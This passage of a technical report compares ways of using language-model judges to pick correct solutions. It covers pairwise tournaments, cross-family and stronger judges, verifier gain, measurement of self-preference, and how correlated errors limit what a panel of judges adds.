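| Pivot tournament, nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

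The smallest number of comparisons tested gave most of the improvement. Comparing every pair took more than nine times as many and added less than three points, or about two or three tasks.

The pivot tournament didn't do as well in tests by Buvanesh and colleagues, where gpt-oss-20b judged its own solutions using a single criterion. SCORPIO's best accuracy on HMMT was 8 points higher than the tournament's, a difference of only two or three problems. On LiveCodeBench v6, SCORPIO matched the tournament's accuracy with less compute.

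### Using another model as the judge

Buvanesh and colleagues also had other models judge Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, again using 20 rounds of SCORPIO. Replacing Qwen3.5-4B with gpt-oss-20b had a large effect:

| Judge | HMMT: ranking error | HMMT: selection accuracy | LiveCodeBench v6: ranking error | LiveCodeBench v6: selection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.17 | 67.6% | 0.23 | 57.0% |
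| gpt-oss-20b | 0.07 | 75.0% | 0.13 | 71.6% |

The improvement could come from gpt-oss-20b being a stronger model, or from it making different mistakes than the model that wrote the solutions. Strength matters, because Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family as the solution writer, also reduced bias and improved selection on both benchmarks.

Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, is a better test of whether using judges that make different mistakes is enough to remove the errors. On LiveCodeBench v6, its squared bias was 0.17, almost the same as Qwen3.5-4B's 0.18, but the two judges often failed on different pairs. Only Qwen3.5-4B was right on 6.2% of pairs, and only Gemma on 7.7%, so replacing one with the other would barely change the total error.

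Combining the two judges could reduce errors, but only to a limited extent. Qwen3.5-4B misranked about 23% of pairs, and Gemma was right and Qwen wrong on 7.7% of all pairs, so both must have been wrong on about 15%. Even choosing the better judge for every pair would leave those errors, slightly more than gpt-oss-20b made alone. If the two judges' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 5% of pairs.

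The Terminal-Bench figures also suggest that using a stronger judge improves accuracy more than repeating a weaker judge's judgments. Averaging 16 judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a pairwise accuracy of 77.5%, while a single judgment based on GPT-5.5's reasoning gave 80.1%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older model than GPT-5.5, still improved the choice among GPT-5.5's attempts, so a judge can help without being as capable as the model that wrote the solutions.

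A broader study, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used 37 models on mathematics, logic puzzles and knowledge questions, but no code. The judges accepted or rejected one solution at a time. Lu and colleagues measured how much better the accepted solutions were than the full set:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct.

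For example, if 60% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones, 77% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 17 points.

For recent reasoning models, the gain was largest when the judge and the writer came from different model families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model judged itself. The gain also shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong solutions, but slightly fewer wrong solutions from other families.

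One reason may be that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of responses from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A model that checks its work before answering has already removed many of the mistakes it can recognise, so when it judges its own answer, it is looking for mistakes it has already missed at least once.

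However, strength may explain part of this result too. Many models in other families are weaker than the strongest models in the study, so their mistakes are probably easier to find than those of the strongest models. A fair test would have two judges equally good at the task, one from the writer's family and one from another, judge the same solutions.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge shows self-preference when it favours an answer because it wrote that answer. This matters if the pool contains solutions by several models. When a model chooses among only its own attempts, a general preference for its own work gives none of them an advantage.

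Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge can choose its own wrong answer for other reasons, such as not knowing how to solve the problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using pairs of comparisons on problems the judge got wrong. The judge compares its own wrong answer with a correct one, then compares another model's wrong answer with the same correct one. If the judge gives its own answer a 40% chance of being right and the other model's answer 35%, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

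They repeated four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and nine datasets, including mathematics and Python problems. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method would have measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. For example, on reading questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly, it gave its own answer an average probability of 30% and other models' wrong answers 6.5 percentage points more.

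Some self-preference remained. On a set of chat prompts, it was about zero or slightly negative for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but rose to 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Other language models labeled those prompts, so "wrong" means that those models judged the answer to be worse. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer ones may behave differently.

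A difference between the two comparisons also doesn't prove that the judge recognises its own writing. Two wrong answers can contain different mistakes, and a judge is likely to find its own mistake more convincing because it may make the same one again while checking. This is equally bad for someone choosing a solution, but hiding who wrote each solution or rewriting the text wouldn't fix it.

Hard-to-find errors can also look like self-preference. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), the paper that introduced the step-labelled mathematics solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those solutions may have contained the most subtle errors.

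### Panels of judges

If several judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would quickly become reliable. The benefit is much smaller if they tend to fail on the same items. With n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges of chat responses, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, adding judges with that correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

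Neither panel judged code or mathematics, where a judge can check more of its answer and errors may be less correlated. But when Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B judged programs, they also shared far more errors than they would have if their errors were independent.

Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less trustworthy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item. If the nine judges gave the same wrong label on each of those 51 items, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.
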